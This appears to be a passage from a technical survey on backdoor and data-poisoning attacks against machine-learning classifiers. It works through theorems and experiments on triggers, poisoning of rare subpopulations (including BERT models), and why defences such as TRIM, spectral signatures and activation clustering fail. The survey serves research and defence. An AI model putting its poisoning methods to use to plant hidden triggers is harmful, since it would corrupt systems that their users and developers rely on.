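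Manoj and Blum prove that, under certain assumptions, training a model to resist every permitted trigger without identifying the poisoned examples is nearly the same problem as filtering the training set. They use robust error, which counts an example as wrong if any permitted trigger would make the classifier mislabel it. They assume that the defender knows the full set of permitted triggers, that none of these triggers changes a true label, that there are enough clean examples, and that the VC dimension is finite for robust error as well.

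A classifier with low robust error ignores the trigger, so it disagrees with the false labels on poisoned examples. If many examples are poisoned, no classifier can have low robust error on the whole training set. The defender can therefore minimise robust error and reject the set if the result is too high. If the error is low enough, the resulting classifier is robust. The defender learns whether the set is badly contaminated, but not which examples are poisoned.

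Manoj and Blum tried this on MNIST with an "X" in the corner of the image as the trigger and "0" as the adversary's label. After ordinary training with 5% poisoned examples, the backdoor worked on essentially every triggered image. They then used adversarial training, which approximately minimises robust error by training on deliberately altered images. This kept the backdoor's success rate at 5% or below, even with 30% poisoned examples. Robust error on the training set rose from 9% with no poisoning to 13% with 5% poisoned examples and 41% with 30%. Their estimates could be off by about two percentage points, so poisoning at a rate of 0.2%, as in the Southwest example, would probably not show up.

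By filtering, Manoj and Blum mean finding a subset of the training set on which minimising robust error gives a classifier that is also robust on new data. Robust generalization means obtaining such a classifier by any method. Their two theorems, for target errors of at most 10%, run as follows:

- If at most a third of the examples are poisoned, a filter that keeps nearly all the clean examples and leaves a set with low robust error gives robust generalization.
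- If at most a sixth are poisoned, a learner that generalizes robustly with twice that share of poisoned examples gives a filter. The defender splits the set at random into two halves, trains on each, and deletes the examples that each classifier gets wrong in the other half.

The theorems show that the two problems need similar amounts of data, but not that filtering is hard. Neither theorem assumes uniform data. The problems need similar amounts of computation only if the defender can minimize robust error efficiently, which is possible for linear classifiers with suitable sets of triggers. Manoj and Blum note that their kind of argument doesn't explain how neural networks generalize.

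The theorems also guarantee little for rare groups, because they bound average error. Suppose the filter accepts a robust error of 1%. With 100 mislabelled Southwest planes among 50,000 examples, h* has an error of only 0.2%, so the filter returns the whole set unchanged. A classifier that labels every Southwest plane a truck also meets the 1% target, because those planes have a probability of one in a million. Ruling this out would require a target below one in a million. Since the number of clean examples the theorems require grows with the inverse square of the target, that would take at least on the order of 10¹² examples.

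### From adversarial examples to backdoors

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The main theorem of *Attack of the Tails* shows how to turn such examples into a backdoor that works on unaltered inputs. Suppose that, for each of m edge-case inputs, an alteration of size at most ε produces the adversary's label. Then, under a condition on the network's internal values, the adversary can change the weights of a single layer so that the unaltered inputs get that label, while the network's outputs on a given list of clean examples stay exactly the same.

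The construction replaces the layer's weight matrix W with W′. For a clean example, W′ has to produce the same values as W did. For an edge-case input, W′ has to produce what W produced for the altered version, and the later layers then do the rest. These requirements are linear equations in W′. They have a solution if the layer's inputs for all the examples, clean and edge-case, are linearly independent. If X is the matrix with these inputs as its rows, this means that X has full row rank, or equivalently that XXᵀ is invertible. The smallest solution satisfies

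‖W − W′‖ ≤ ε√m / σ,

where σ is the smallest singular value of X, a number close to zero when the rows are nearly dependent. The theorem also assumes that each layer's weights have norm at most 1. The Southwest experiment used 784 training images of the planes, counting rotated copies, so √m is 28. The bound is then smaller than the cap on the layer's own norm only if ε/σ is below 1/28.

Reviewer 3 at NeurIPS doubted that the full-rank condition holds in practice, because a network's internal values are usually highly correlated and have low rank. If the condition fails, the bound is vacuous. Counting rows supports this doubt for full datasets. A layer with 2,000 inputs can have at most 2,000 linearly independent rows, so the condition can't hold for all 60,000 MNIST digits. It may hold for 1,000 of them, and the paper reports a case where it does.

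Low rank doesn't rule out the backdoor, though. If the clean examples don't span the layer's input space, the adversary can change the weights along the unused directions without affecting clean outputs, as in Manoj and Blum's linear example. The change affects edge-case inputs only if they have a component along those directions. If the clean examples span the whole space, any change to W alters the layer's output on at least one of them, and the exact construction fails. An approximate version might still work, because small changes in the layer's output don't always change the predicted label.

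The full-rank condition is also enough for a backdoor without adversarial examples. The adversary could choose W′ so that each Southwest plane produces the same values as some clean truck. Adversarial examples only make the required change smaller. So the theorem weakly supports the paper's conclusion that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples.

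The theorem concerns fixed lists of examples, so it doesn't depend on the data distribution. The proof also gives a lower bound on the change, and this bound grows as an edge-case input gets closer to a clean one inside the network. The paper presents this as indirect support for using edge cases. But the bound depends on distance, and a rare input can lie very close to a common one. Like the paper's two propositions, the theorem doesn't cover training on poisoned examples.

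### Trigger direction and the shape of the data

Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, do analyse training on poisoned data. They are a different team from the one behind *Attack of the Tails*. In their setting, the adversary poisons examples at a rate ρ by adding a fixed vector η to the input and setting the label to 0. For squared error, and for triggers that are long enough relative to the gap between the classes in that direction, they prove

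clean risk ≤ (r + Ch)/(1 − ρ)

backdoor risk ≤ (r + Ch)/ρ.

Clean risk is the model's expected error on clean inputs, and backdoor risk is its expected error on triggered inputs, with 0 counted as the right answer. r is the model's risk on the poisoned mixture it was trained on, which usually shrinks as the training set grows, and C is a constant. h is the probability that a clean input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class mean, measured along the trigger's direction, for whichever class makes that probability larger. A longer trigger reduces h, as does a trigger direction in which the data varies less, but more data does not.

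Changing the poisoning rate moves the two bounds in opposite directions. In an MNIST test with a faint 2-by-2 patch, the backdoor worked on 41% of triggered images at a rate of 0.1%, 92% at 1% and 98% at 5%. Clean accuracy stayed at about 98% up to a rate of 50% and fell to 42% at 99%. The theory assumes a fixed rate, and Wang, Xian and colleagues leave open when an attack succeeds if the rate shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. Manoj and Blum's theorem allows a shrinking rate, but only for a learner that fits the training set perfectly.

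The result on direction assumes that both classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, that an unpoisoned model's risk falls as a power of the number of examples n, and that the poisoned model's risk on its own training mixture falls at the same rate. Under these assumptions, among all triggers of a given length, the one along the eigenvector of Σ with the smallest eigenvalue minimises both clean and backdoor risk. The clean data varies least in this direction. An attack counts as successful if both risks fall at least as fast as an unpoisoned model's clean risk. With a trigger in this direction, the attack succeeds if the trigger's squared length is at least c₂ ln n and fails if it is at most c₁ ln n, for some constants c₁ < c₂.

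The proof establishes slightly less than this, because it minimises the bounds on the risks rather than the risks themselves. It also contains a slip in the statement that the best direction minimises ηᵀΣ⁻¹η. The smallest-variance direction maximises that quantity, which makes the clean density at the triggered inputs small, so the choice of direction is still right for the bounds.

The paper's simulation uses two-dimensional data with a variance of 3 along the first coordinate and 1/2 along the second. The class means are (−3, 0) and (3, 0). The table gives the overlap between one class before and after a trigger of length 3 shifts it, where overlap is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two distributions. The last row spreads the same total variance evenly across both coordinates.

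| Direction of the trigger | Variance in that direction | Shift in standard deviations | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 3 | 1.7 | 39% |
| Second coordinate | 1/2 | 4.2 | 3.4% |
| Any, with equal variances | 1.75 | 2.3 | 26% |

Where the shifted and unshifted data overlap, similar inputs have conflicting labels, and the model can't fit both. With equal variances, the adversary can't reduce this overlap by changing the trigger's direction. Variance is also equal in every direction on the uniform cube, so the adversary can't exploit it there either. When variances are unequal, a trigger of the same length can cause far less conflict in one direction than in another. In Wang, Xian and colleagues' simulation, which used 100 training examples and a poisoning rate of 20%, backdoor error was indeed lowest for triggers along the second coordinate.

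The low overlap also helps a defender who knows the clean distribution. Suppose 100 of 50,000 examples carry the trigger along the second coordinate. Flagging every example whose second coordinate exceeds 3 catches about 50 of the poisoned examples and, on average, fewer than one clean example. The same cut-off along the first coordinate, measured from a class mean, would flag about 4% of that class's clean examples. So poisoned examples are easiest to find along the direction that is best for storing the backdoor.

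In the extreme case, the clean data doesn't vary at all in some direction. Wang, Xian and colleagues prove that a trigger of any length then succeeds, as in Manoj and Blum's linear example. They suggest this explains why invisible triggers work on images, since image data often lies close to a lower-dimensional surface.

These results concern added patterns, whose direction and length the adversary can choose, whereas an adversary using a natural trigger can only choose among existing groups. The analysis also assumes that the density of each class keeps falling with distance from its mean. In a mixture of subpopulations, the density rises again wherever there is a small, distant group, so the theorem on direction doesn't apply to the long-tailed data where natural triggers are found.

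## Poisoning the smallest group in a mixture of subpopulations

Jagielski and colleagues use a simplified version of Feldman's mixture model to prove a theorem about poisoning data from groups of unequal mass. The adversary mislabels examples of one rare group, and the number of poisoned examples needed depends on that group's mass.

### Mixtures and local learners

In Feldman's model, the subpopulations don't overlap and all members of a subpopulation have the same true label. Each of the N subpopulations gets a frequency drawn at random from a fixed list, and its mass is that frequency divided by the sum of all N frequencies. The learner doesn't know which subpopulation got which frequency. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* points out that the mixture is uniform if the list has only one entry, 1/N.

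Feldman also assumes that a classifier's prediction on a training example tends to match its prediction on a random new member of the same group, which he calls coupling. Nearest-neighbour classifiers show coupling because they copy labels from the most similar training examples. Feldman proves that linear classifiers in high dimensions show it when the groups are sufficiently uncorrelated, and argues that deep networks probably do too.

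With coupling, an accurate learner has to fit the label of an example even when it is the only one from its group. In the Zipf mixture of 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, each lone example that the learner fails to fit adds about one in 100,000 to its expected error. Fitting lone examples remains the best policy when some labels are wrong, as long as each observed label is still more likely to be right than any other. An adversary can exploit this, because a single poisoned example can decide the label of a group that has no other example in the training set. By a short calculation, about 37,000 of the 50,000 groups have no example before poisoning.

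Jagielski and colleagues consider k groups and two labels. The learner is given each input's group but not the groups' masses. A learner is locally dependent if the label it assigns to a group depends only on the training labels in that group. Their theorem covers locally dependent learners that minimise the number of training errors and so assign each group its majority label.

### The theorem and its proof

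According to Theorem 7.1, for any training set of n examples, some attack with at most n/k poisoned examples makes every such learner return its original classifier with probability below 1/2. If the smallest group has mass a, fewer than 2an poisoned examples are enough with probability at least 1 − exp(−an/2).

In the proof of the n/k bound, the adversary picks the group with the fewest training examples. Since k groups share n examples, this group has at most n/k. The adversary then adds a copy of each example in the group with the opposite label. For example, a group with ten examples labelled "plane" would gain ten copies labelled "truck".

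The proof's conclusion that the group's label changes does not follow, because the attack only produces a tie. A learner that breaks ties with a coin toss keeps the old label with probability 1/2, and other tie-breaking rules may always keep it. One more poisoned example breaks the tie, so the bound should be n/k + 1.

For the other bound, the number of training examples from the smallest group follows a binomial distribution with mean an. Chernoff's inequality bounds the probability that this number is more than twice its mean. The paper wrongly gives this bound as exp(−an/2), while the usual form of the inequality gives exp(−an/3).

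The table shows how much this matters for a training set of 100,000. The last column gives the probability, calculated directly, that fewer than 2an poisoned examples do not outnumber the group's own examples.

| Mass a | Expected examples | 2an | Published bound on failure | Corrected bound | Direct calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 200 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
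| 0.0001 | 10 | 20 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 0.7% |

The theorem's practical conclusion holds despite both mistakes. The published bound for the larger group is false, but the true probability of failure is still negligible. For the smaller group, the attack succeeds with probability above 0.99, as the paper's formula implies, although the corrected inequality alone guarantees only 0.96.

### Why unequal masses make the attack cheaper

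The masses of k groups add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/k, and it equals 1/k only if the mixture is uniform. If 100,000 examples come from 1,000 groups, the n/k bound is 100 poisoned examples, whatever the masses. But if one group has a mass of only 0.0001, 20 poisoned examples are almost always enough. Jagielski and colleagues give an example with 1,000 training examples in five groups, where the smallest group has a mass of 1% and the bound falls from 200 to 20.

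When groups have unequal masses, the smallest attack needs fewer poisoned examples, but each poisoned example adds no more error. Changing the label of a group with mass a takes about a·n poisoned examples, where n is the size of the training set, and adds a to the error rate, so each poisoned example adds about 1/n whether the group is common or rare. A rare group suits an adversary who wants to change the answer for that group in particular, such as one airline's planes.

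The theorem concerns natural inputs, so it describes a backdoor only when the rare group is itself the trigger. A backdoor with an added pattern works on inputs that are essentially absent from the clean data, so the attacker does not have to outnumber correctly labeled examples.

### When the labels balance

Suppose a defender finds ten planes labelled "plane" and ten similar planes labelled "truck". Honest labellers may have written "plane" and an adversary added the planes labelled "truck", or the reverse. If the adversary adds new members of the group instead of copies of existing ones, both histories produce data with exactly the same distribution. Any rule for choosing which ten to delete must therefore be wrong at least half the time under one of the two histories.

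Finding the false labels is therefore information-theoretically hard. This argument doesn't require uniform data or even a rare group, though balancing the labels takes fewer false labels when the group is rare.

A defender can still easily notice that something is wrong. If honest labels are independently right 99% of the time, the labels in a group of twenty would almost never split evenly by chance. The copies in the published proof are even easier to notice because each image appears twice with different labels. The defender could drop the whole group, but that would also discard the honest examples.

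An adversary who adds thirty poisoned examples to a group of ten makes the poisoned label the majority in that group. A defender who then deletes the examples with the minority label removes only the clean ones.

A limit on the number of poisoned examples would help the defender. If the adversary can add at most 19 examples, any group in which one label leads by 20 or more must have had the same majority before the attack. Only small groups and groups with nearly balanced labels would remain ambiguous.

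### Information from outside the group

Theorem 7.1 does not account for trusted labels. If all members of a group share a true label, one trusted example from the group is enough to tell which half of its labels is false. Finding that example by random checking is slow when the group is rare, but a person can look at twenty photographs with conflicting labels in a minute.

Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that their result covers only algorithmic defences that use no human input. They suggest using a diverse and carefully annotated validation set, but note that this requires knowing which groups an adversary might attack.

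The theorem also doesn't cover learners that share information across groups. Thousands of training examples of other planes are evidence against labeling Southwest's planes as trucks, but a locally dependent learner by definition doesn't use that evidence.

In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) measured how much outside information can help against an attack that changes only labels. The attack relabels 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images to teach a network a backdoor triggered by an added pattern. For each image, their check computes the share of its 20 nearest neighbours with a different label. They scored the check by the probability that it ranks a random relabelled image above a random untouched one, so guessing would score 0.5.

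In a test where the backdoor made the network classify dogs as cats, the check scored 0.546 when it measured similarity with the poisoned network's own features. It scored 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without the labels. The poisoned network had fit the false labels, so its features no longer separated mislabeled images well from correctly labeled ones.

This success depends on correctly labelled neighbours. The attack relabelled 1,416 of the 5,000 dogs, so most dogs still had the right label. If a rare group had ten correctly labelled examples and 19 poisoned ones, and lay far from all other images in feature space, an average of about 68% of a correctly labelled example's neighbours would have a different label, compared with 36% for a poisoned example. The check would therefore flag the correctly labelled examples. It could work only if the features placed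 the group near correctly labelled images from outside the group.

### Attacks on real groups

Jagielski and colleagues tested label-flipping attacks on small photographs, faces, film reviews and census records. The adversary couldn't see the training set but had separate data from the same distribution. It defined groups either by annotations, such as age and race, or by clustering inputs into 100 groups using a neural network's internal representation. It then added members of one group to the training set with a wrong label.

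The table shows how many percentage points the clustering method's attacks took off accuracy on new members of the attacked group. Each figure is an average over the five worst-hit groups, so it describes vulnerable groups rather than typical ones. Poisoning rates are relative to the size of the attacked group.

| Data and model | Rate 0.5 | Rate 1 | Rate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 16.3 | 32.7 | 48.0 |
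| CIFAR-10, large network | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 |
| Faces, only last layer trained | 9.4 | 13.2 | 33.5 |
| Faces, all layers trained | 24.4 | 38.5 | 43.2 |
| Film reviews, only last layers trained | 1.4 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Film reviews, all layers trained | 3.5 | 12.9 | 30.3 |
| Census records, small network | 19.1 | 34.3 | 36.7 |

If a group's honest labels agree, a rate of 0.5 would do no damage to a locally dependent learner, and a rate of 2 would make it mislabel the whole group. Real networks evidently don't take a simple majority vote within each group, because in the experiments a rate of 0.5 already did damage and no group fell to 0% accuracy even at a rate of 2.

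Models seem to treat similar inputs alike to some extent. Poisoning clusters based on the small CIFAR-10 network's last layer lowered accuracy on them by 32.7 points at a poisoning rate of 1, compared with 18.7 for clusters based on raw pixels. Clusters taken from a different network were less effective against the large CIFAR-10 model, with drops of about 16 points. Jagielski and colleagues also tried an existing attack that targets 30 chosen images. It made the model misclassify 13.4% of the images when they came from one cluster and 7.2% when they were picked at random from one class.

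Optimising the poisoned images made the attack on the face model more effective when only the model's last layer was trained. Across ten groups at a poisoning rate of 1, the average drop in accuracy rose from 8.4 points with plain label flipping to 38.6 with the strongest method. That method was too slow to run on the fully trained model, where a faster approximation did no better than plain label flipping.

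The attacks also lowered accuracy outside the chosen group, by an average of 1.3 points for the large CIFAR-10 network at a rate of 1. The attacked groups had about 181 members in a training set of 25,000, so the extra errors inside them added less than half a point to the overall error. By this estimate, about three quarters of the extra errors fell outside the group. A backdoor that affected only its trigger would have been much less visible in the overall accuracy.

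### Tests of existing defences

Jagielski and colleagues tried four defences that look for poisoned training examples. TRIM repeatedly trains a model and drops the examples that it fits worst. SEVER drops examples with an unusual influence on training. The researchers gave both methods the exact number of poisoned examples, which a real defender wouldn't know. The table gives the drop in accuracy for four groups of faces at a poisoning rate of 2, with only the model's last layer trained.

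| Group | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| 2 | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| 3 | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 24 | 26 | 18 |

The average drop fell from 33 points to 12 with TRIM and about 18 with SEVER. This improvement is substantial but unreliable, since TRIM did nothing for the fourth group. On film reviews, TRIM didn't help the partly trained model and reduced the damage to the fully trained one by only about 8%.

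TRIM succeeded even though poisoned examples outnumbered honest ones two to one. When most examples in an isolated group are poisoned, a method that drops badly fitted examples should remove the honest ones. This happened in a small synthetic example with three groups of 20, where Jagielski and colleagues added 30 poisoned examples to one group and TRIM made the attack worse. TRIM probably worked on the faces because they resembled other, correctly labelled faces closely enough for the false labels to fit badly.

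The other two defences use a network's internal representation. Activation clustering looks for a suspicious cluster, and spectral signatures looks for examples that stand out along the main direction of variation.

| Data and poisoning rate | Defence | Poisoned examples found | Training set removed | Drop before | Drop after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, rate 1 | Activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 | 18.8 |
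| Faces, rate 1 | Spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 | 29.0 |
| Film reviews, rate 2 | Activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 | 47.7 |
| Film reviews, rate 2 | Spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 | 51.7 |

Spectral signatures did no better on the film reviews than deleting 15% of them at random, which would find about 15% of the poisoned ones. On faces, activation clustering found every poisoned example but removed so much other data that the group hardly recovered. These results show that four particular methods can fail on the groups where the attacks did the most damage, but not that every method must fail.

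### Partly local learners and larger models

*Fragile Giants* (2024) relaxes the all-or-nothing definition of local dependence by comparing a learner's predictions on a training example with its predictions on random members of the same group. The learner is δ-local if the total variation distance between the two distributions of predictions is always at most δ, so a learner with δ = 0 treats all members of a group alike.

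The accompanying theorem is proved only for δ = 0. It covers an adversary who changes existing labels instead of adding examples, and it applies to any group, not just the smallest. The adversary must change just over half of the group's labels, or about 51 in a group of 100. The attack leaves the inputs and the size of the group unchanged, so a defender who checks only those will not detect it.

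It is unclear how far the theorem extends to networks that memorise their training data. Suppose a group contains both labels and a network fits every one of its training examples. The network predicts "plane" on some of these examples and "truck" on others, so its predictions on the two sets can't both match its predictions on a random member of the group. A short calculation shows that δ must then be at least 1/2, so a network that fits a poisoned group perfectly is far from local in this sense.

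The paper's 1,626 poisoning experiments covered census records, internet comments and photographs of celebrities. Poisoning generally did more damage to larger models. When the attacked group had twice as many false labels as true ones, the average damage was greater in the largest models than in the smallest by 89% on census records, 45% on comments and 22% on photographs.

The difference between models was greatest for medium-sized groups. In a group of 314 non-toxic comments about Buddhism, the attack reduced accuracy by 2 points for BERT Tiny, a very small language model, and by 82 for the larger BERT Medium. In large groups, the attack affected all the models about equally.

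The smallest groups were hard to poison, with an average loss of only 4 points for comments and 9 for photographs, even at high poisoning rates. This conflicts with a simple reading of Theorem 7.1, under which the smallest group should be the easiest to attack. The models probably didn't treat these annotated groups as units, so they learned the false labels without applying them to new members. Annotations such as "old" and "pale skin" don't necessarily match the categories a network uses internally.

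### Why some groups resist

In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) looked for properties that make a group easy to poison. They studied linear classifiers on 1,430 synthetic two-dimensional datasets and on census records. The attacker could choose both the inputs and the labels of the poisoned examples. They measured difficulty as the number of poisoned examples needed to make the classifier mislabel half the group, divided by the size of the clean training set.

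Most groups were easy to attack when even a classifier trained on clean data performed poorly. In one such dataset, the hardest of the four groups shown required poisoned examples equal to 3.5% of the data. Difficulty varied much more when the two classes were well separated, from about 5% to 36% in another dataset. That dataset had sixteen clusters, which would each hold about 6% of the data on average, so some groups needed several times as many poisoned examples as they had members.

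A group's size didn't predict how hard it was to poison. A better predictor was how much worse a classifier must do on the clean data to mislabel the group. Rose and colleagues estimated this by finding the lowest loss among classifiers that got at least half the group wrong and subtracting the clean classifier's loss. If other examples surround the group, a linear classifier can't change its answer there without making mistakes elsewhere, so those examples make the attack harder.

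For a locally dependent learner, relabelling one group causes no errors elsewhere, so the extra error equals the group's mass and only the group's size matters in Theorem 7.1. A linear classifier has little spare capacity, so the group's position matters too.

Descriptions of the group were less useful. Among female clerical workers in the census data, the attack needed poisoned examples equal to 7% of the 15,682-example training set (about 1,100) for those listed as "not in family", but only 2% (about 300) for those listed as "unmarried". The two groups were similar in size, and the clean classifier labeled everyone in both correctly. These figures describe particular attacks on linear classifiers, so a better attack might need fewer examples.

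### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a limit that applies however a learner treats groups. They conjecture that if the best possible learner needs q clean examples to label a certain input reliably, then with n training examples, no defence can tolerate more than a constant multiple of n/q poisoned ones. The conjecture assumes an adversary who knows the clean distribution and can add or remove examples.

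If nothing else in the data predicts a group's label, a learner needs an example from the group to learn it. Drawing one from a group of mass *a* takes about 1/*a* examples, so the limit on poisoned examples becomes a multiple of *a* × *n*, where *n* is the size of the training set. For a group of mass 0.0001 and a training set of 100,000, the limit is on the order of ten poisoned examples, in line with Theorem 7.1.

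Wang, Levine and Feizi prove the conjecture in three settings. In the setting closest to the mixture model, there are m equally likely inputs with unrelated labels. Learning then takes on the order of m clean examples, and no defence can tolerate more than on the order of n/m poisoned ones. The other two settings are also uniform, with all classes equally common. The conjecture is unproved in general, so it doesn't by itself settle the case of non-uniform data.

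The conjecture also suggests how to build a good defence. One method, Deep Partition Aggregation, splits the training set into many parts, trains a model on each and takes a vote. Adding or removing one example affects only one part and so changes at most one vote. If each model can learn from less data, the defender can use more parts and tolerate more poisoning. Wang, Levine and Feizi trained on altered copies of each image, which roughly doubled the number of poisoned examples the method could provably tolerate on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on traffic signs.

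Rare groups benefit less from splitting the training data. If a defender splits CIFAR-10 into 250 parts and trains a model on each, the dataset's 30 green cars can appear in at most 30 parts. At least 220 models therefore train on no green cars and have to classify them using what they learned from other cars.

A separate theorem in the paper holds for any data distribution. If two distributions have total variation distance d, an adversary who is given n examples from one can replace dn of them on average so that the result looks exactly like n draws from the other. Two mixtures that differ only in the label of a group with mass α have distance α, so replacing about αn examples makes one look exactly like the other. No learner, locally dependent or not, can then tell which mixture was the original.

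A defender can avoid this problem only with a reason to rule out one of the mixtures. For Southwest planes, the other planes in the training set provide that reason. But suppose a rare slang word appears in a few online comments, and the model has to learn whether it is an insult. If nothing else in the data bears on the word's meaning, the poisoned comments are indistinguishable from honest comments in a world where the word means the opposite.

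## When poisoned examples look the same as a natural feature

A defender can look for false labels, but some poisoned examples have true labels and plausible content. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nobody can tell such examples from natural data without assumptions about the data distribution. They then propose an assumption under which a defender can provably find the poisoned examples.

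### Hats and tennis balls

Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature as any function that returns 1 for inputs with some property, such as containing cat ears, and 0 for the rest. They define a trigger as a transformation that the adversary applies to training examples, such as pasting a red square onto an image and changing its label. Each trigger has a matching feature, which returns 1 on exactly the inputs that the transformation can produce. A trigger's feature therefore fits the same definition as a natural feature like cat ears.

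Two experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, illustrate the point. In the first, the researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a photograph of something else then shifted the trained model's prediction towards "cat". In the second, they did not alter the training set. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and pasting a tennis ball onto a picture of a fish makes an ordinary model classify the picture as "tennis ball".

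The tennis ball isn't an attack under the paper's formal definition, which requires the adversary to alter some training examples. It is closer to the "natural trojans" of the TrojAI programme. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, found 315 such weaknesses in 54 models from trusted sources, with at least one in every model. One image classifier put 93.82% of ImageNet's validation images in the same wrong class when a patch covered 0.9% of the picture. The researchers attribute the weaknesses mainly to the composition of the datasets. Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026), in *Statistical Adversaries*, found patterns in ImageNet that correlate with particular labels and shift the predictions of models with different architectures.

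### Ten photographs of a hat

Khaddaj and colleagues argue from examples and don't state a theorem. Comparing two ways the same training set could have been produced makes their argument exact. Suppose a set of 50,000 photographs in ten equally common classes includes ten photographs of cats wearing the same unusual red hat, which appears in no other photograph.

In the honest case, 0.02% of the pictures at the source show a cat in this hat, perhaps because a pet shop posts there. In the poisoned case, the source has no hats, and an adversary replaces each training example, with probability 0.02%, with one of the pet shop's hat pictures. Both training sets consist of independent draws from the same mixture of 99.98% ordinary pictures and 0.02% hats, so the total variation distance between their distributions is zero. A detector that catches the attack 90% of the time therefore also raises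 a false alarm on 90% of honest training sets. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) describes poisoned data with the same kind of mixture and derives a no-free-lunch theorem.

The data fits both explanations equally well, so the defender's conclusion depends on their prior beliefs. If one dataset in 100 is poisoned, one adversary in 1,000 would choose this hat, and one honest source in 10,000 has this quirk, the probability of an attack is about 9%. If only one honest source in a million has the quirk, the probability rises to about 91%.

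Further facts can distinguish planted hats from natural ones. If the defender knows that cats wear the hat no more often than other subjects, the chance that ten naturally occurring hats would all be on cats is 10⁻¹⁰. The original photographs would show whether someone pasted the hats in. A second sample of 50,000 from the same source, collected out of the adversary's reach, should contain about ten hats if they occur naturally and none if the adversary planted them. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the same distinction, describing a trigger's correlation with its label as a product of distorted sampling that is absent from the true distribution.

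A small trusted sample is much less useful when the feature is rare. *SCR* (2026), a method for finding poisoned examples, assumes that the defender has a few clean, labelled reference images. With 500 of them, the chance of seeing at least one hat in the honest history is under 10%, so finding none is only weak evidence of poisoning. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 15,000 images.

The argument requires a defender who can't rule out that the feature occurs naturally in the data source. It doesn't require the data to be either uniform or uneven. A defender who knew the exact distribution, however uneven, could rule out either poisoning or a natural origin. Assuming uniform data gives the defender that knowledge, but nobody knows the exact distribution of photographs.

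### What earlier defences take for granted

If detection is impossible without assumptions, every working defence must make some. Khaddaj and colleagues identify four kinds of assumption, and a rare natural trigger poses a problem for all four.

Some defences rely on the trigger being a small added pattern, which a Southwest plane is not. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) likewise reports that physical objects used as triggers resist every defence aimed at digital patterns.

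Other defences rely on poisoned examples forming a separate cluster in a network's internal representation. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi and colleagues (2023) built attacks that spread the poisoned examples out to evade these defences. When a backdoor is planted through a rare natural group, the cluster may well exist, but it also contains unpoisoned examples from the group, so a defender who finds it still can't tell whether anyone tampered with it.

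A defence by Jin, Sun and Rinard assumes that poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones. This is true of Southwest planes labelled "truck", but also of an honest group that resembles nothing else in the data, so the defence gives no reason to keep that group. The assumption fails for the hats, because a picture of a cat in a hat still helps a model learn what cats look like. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) reports a similar confusion with another behavioural test, which checks whether a prediction stays the same when every pixel value is multiplied by a constant. Some honest CIFAR-10 images scored as high as poisoned ones would, because the network relied on an accidental pattern in them.

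The last kind of assumption is that, in the clean data, features with more examples than the adversary can poison are enough for good accuracy. The voting method Deep Partition Aggregation depends on this assumption, but long-tailed data violates it because small groups matter for accuracy in such data.

### The strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume instead that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature's support is the set of training examples that have it. To define strength, they use the margin, which is a model's score for an example's training label minus its highest score for any other label. Let g(k) be the average margin on examples with the feature when the model trains on a random subset that contains exactly k other examples with it. The strength at k is the gain from one more:

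s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If p training examples are poisoned and each random subset contains a share α of the training set, a typical subset contains αp poisoned examples. The assumption is that at k = αp, the backdoor's strength exceeds that of every other feature with p supporting examples by at least some δ > 0.

They justify this by the attack's success. A model trained without poisoned examples should do badly on triggered inputs, and one trained with all p of them should do well. The average gain per poisoned example is (g(p) − g(0))/p, so the strength must be at least that large for some k. A backdoor that works with few poisoned examples is therefore strong in this sense. If the margin has to rise by 12, ten poisoned examples must contribute an average of 1.2 each, but 1,000 need to contribute only 0.012 each.

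The justification implies that the strength is large at some k, but the assumption requires it to be large at αp. In one experiment with a poisoning rate of 5%, the margin had already levelled off when half the poisoned examples were present, so the strength there was practically zero and the assumption failed. Training on 30% of the data at a time fixed this, but a defender who doesn't know the number of poisoned examples would have to guess that percentage.

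### Datamodels and the search

Measuring a feature's strength directly requires knowing which examples have the feature, which is what the defender is trying to find out. Khaddaj and colleagues avoid this problem by using datamodels. A datamodel for an example z assigns a weight to each of the n training examples. The sum of the weights in any training subset approximates the margin on z of a model trained on that subset. To fit the weights, they trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, which took about 40 seconds per network and roughly a day in total on 16 graphics processors.

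Their first lemma gives the strength of any feature in terms of these weights. For each example with the feature, the relevant quantity is the average weight of the training examples that have the feature minus the average weight of those that don't. The feature's strength is the mean of this quantity over all examples with the feature, up to an error of C√ε·n^(1/4), where ε is the datamodels' mean squared error and C is a constant. If each hat photograph raises the margin on the other hat photographs by 0.3, and photographs without hats have no effect on average, the hat's strength is 0.3.

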